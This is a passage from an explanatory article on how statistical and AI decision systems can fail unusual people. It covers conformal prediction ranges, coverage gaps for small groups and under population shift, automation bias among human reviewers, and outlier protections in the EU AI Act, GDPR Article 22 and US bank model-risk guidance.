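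3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest. For 90% coverage, take the error at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, and call it q.
4. For each new house, give the range from the prediction − q to the prediction + q.

With 99 calibration records, q is the 90th smallest error. If that error is $30,000 and the model values a new house at $240,000, the range is $210,000 to $270,000.

If the new house comes from the same population as the calibration records, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined list. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the range contains the true price. In general, with n calibration records, the probability that the range contains the true price is at least 90% and, if no errors are tied, at most 90% + 1/(n + 1).

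The same method can produce a set of labels. A grading model might return "A" for one student and "A or B" for another, and a school could send every student with more than one possible grade to a teacher. Abstaining this way has a guaranteed error rate, but only on average over all students.

### How 90% coverage can fail a small group

Suppose 5% of cases belong to an unusual group, and the ranges contain the truth for only 40% of that group. Overall coverage is still 90% if coverage for everyone else is about 92.6%:

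0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 92.6% = 90%

Among 10,000 cases, the method would miss 300 of the 500 people in the unusual group and 700 of the other 9,500, so a member of the group would be about eight times as likely to get a wrong range. The guarantee would still hold if the method missed every member of the group, as long as it covered 94.7% of the others.

The valuer in the invented town could easily have this problem. If nearly all the calibration records are ordinary houses, q reflects the errors on ordinary houses. A range of $30,000 either side of the prediction does not help the owner of a mansion that the model undervalues by $600,000.

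One remedy is to calibrate each group separately, which guarantees 90% coverage within each. Each group needs at least nine calibration records. With fewer, the required position is past the end of the list of errors, so the range is infinite. With exactly nine, q is the largest error, so one extreme record can make the range too wide to be useful.

The developer also has to know which groups matter and record who belongs to them. A hospital that hasn't recorded which patients have chest drains can't calibrate separately for patients without one. Making the groups smaller doesn't solve the problem either. Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved in 2014 that, for continuous inputs and without further assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee 90% coverage at every input and still give ranges narrow enough to be useful.

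### When new cases differ from the calibration records

The rank argument fails if new cases come from a different population. Suppose the unusual group grows from 5% to 50% of cases while coverage within each group stays the same. Overall coverage falls to about 66%, even though the model and the ranges are unchanged. For example, if a developer builds thirty mansions, the ranges may miss all thirty prices.

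A small change in the population can lower average coverage only by a limited amount. If 90% of new cases come from the original population and 10% come from elsewhere, average coverage is at least 0.9 × 90% = 81%, but the people in the new 10% may have no protection.

In 2019, Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues proposed a correction that gives more weight to calibration records that resemble the new cases. If mansions are ten times as common among new cases as in the calibration data, each mansion in that data gets ten times the weight of a home of a type that is equally common in both. This restores the guarantee if the weights are right and the relation between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed. If the calibration data contain no mansions, the correction has no relevant records to weight, and the valuer should refer the case.

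Developers can also monitor coverage as true outcomes arrive and widen the ranges when coverage drops. This works for house prices or weather forecasts, where the outcome soon becomes known. Nobody could have done it for the cancelled A-levels, because there were no exam results to compare with the calculated grades.

### Do human reviewers correct the mistakes?

Reviewers often follow a wrong recommendation even when they have the evidence to reject it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays on a standard scale of suspicion. Each X-ray came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. After ten correct suggestions, the radiologists rated 40 more X-rays, 12 of which had deliberately wrong suggestions.

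| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but when the machine's suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group of radiologists misread most of the X-rays. Because the researchers planted the mistakes, the experiment shows how much radiologists defer to a machine in general, but not whether they defer more or less when a patient is unusual.

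Evidence from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more encouraging. Staff there used software risk scores to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a period when a technical fault caused the software to show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

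The hotline staff didn't know the software had a fault, but they had information beyond the score, including what the caller had told them. This may explain why they did better than the radiologists, although the two tasks differ in many other ways. A reviewer who sees only the model's inputs and its answer is less likely to notice that something important is missing. Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the recommendation might make them defer to the model less, but it takes longer.

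Rare mistakes are also hard to catch because people are more likely to miss things they seldom see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools among other objects, a task similar to screening luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer who has approved hundreds of correct decisions in a row may similarly miss the next wrong one.

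When one safeguard depends on another, their success rates multiply. If a detector flags 80% of the cases that a model gets wrong, and reviewers correct 46% of those, the system corrects only about 37% of the model's mistakes.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets out the most detailed legal duties on these safeguards, but those for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

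The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as exam grading, recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The duties don't apply directly to cars, which have their own EU safety legislation.

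The table draws on the four articles that matter most for outliers: the European Commission's *Article 10*, *Article 13*, *Article 14* and *Article 15*.

| Article | Duty that could help an unusual person | Would a good average accuracy figure be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 10, data | Identify gaps in the data; use data suited to the people and setting concerned | No, but data with very few unusual people might pass |
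| 13, instructions | Describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy | Partly: providers must give results for particular groups only "when appropriate" |
| 14, human oversight | Enable a person to reject the output "in any particular situation" | No |
| 15, accuracy and robustness | Make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults | Perhaps for accuracy, but not for robustness |

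Article 10 requires data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". A representative sample can still contain nobody from a very small group. A developer who wants the model to work for people in that group has to collect more of their records than a representative sample would contain. The duty to identify gaps in the data could require this extra collection, but only for gaps that prevent compliance with the Act.

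The words "free of errors" also don't justify deleting correct records of unusual people.

Article 15 requires providers to declare a system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, but doesn't set a minimum accuracy or require a separate figure for rare cases. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to make a system robust, and these could include referring unfamiliar cases to a person. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, note that the Act doesn't give auditors practical instructions for checking robustness. They also stress that passing a test under one kind of change doesn't show that a system is robust to others. For example, an image classifier could handle random noise but fail in fog.

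Article 14 is the most useful of the four for an unusual case that nobody foresaw, because a person can reject an output without proving that the whole system is faulty. It also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness may not be enough, since *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of this bias. A provider can write a warning, but the hospital or agency that uses the system decides how many cases each reviewer must handle in an hour.

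The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so the Act probably wouldn't cover a harmful scheme like Robodebt, which simply averaged annual income.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018 and can cover simple formulas as well as AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide suitable safeguards.

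Article 22 is especially valuable to outliers because its protection doesn't depend on how common a person's situation is. A company can't refuse a review on the grounds that its model is right 99% of the time. The article's main weakness is that it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it doesn't apply if a person is meaningfully involved. A reviewer who considers each case but usually defers to the model could therefore remove the protection without correcting many mistakes. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

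People can also only contest a decision if they suspect it is wrong. Someone who receives an incorrect debt notice can compare it with their payslips, but a job applicant may never learn that their unusual experience led to a low score.

The EU is considering changes to Article 22 of the GDPR, which the European Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), from the digital rights group EDRi, says the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that an early draft from the member states had dropped this change. The member states agreed on their position on the wider proposal on 21 October 2026, according to *Digitaler Omnibus*, a news page from the German outlet netzpolitik.org. The GDPR changes were still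 only a plan in mid-November, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

### US guidance on bank models

US banking regulators replaced their main guidance on models on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends testing models before use, comparing their outputs with real outcomes, monitoring them for changes and having independent experts challenge them. The guidance is not mandatory, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices.

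The guidance mentions outlier analysis only as one possible way to compare a model's outputs with outcomes, so a bank could choose another method and report only average results. The guidance does not cover simple arithmetic, fixed rules, generative AI or AI agents. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the regulators also withdrew 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models.

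The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, such as financial losses and errors in financial statements. Refusing a loan to an unusual applicant who would have repaid it may cost the bank very little. The bank would also miss the mistake in an ordinary comparison of predictions with outcomes, because a person who never received the loan has no repayment record. To find such mistakes, a bank would have to review a sample of refusals by hand or lend to some applicants its model would reject.
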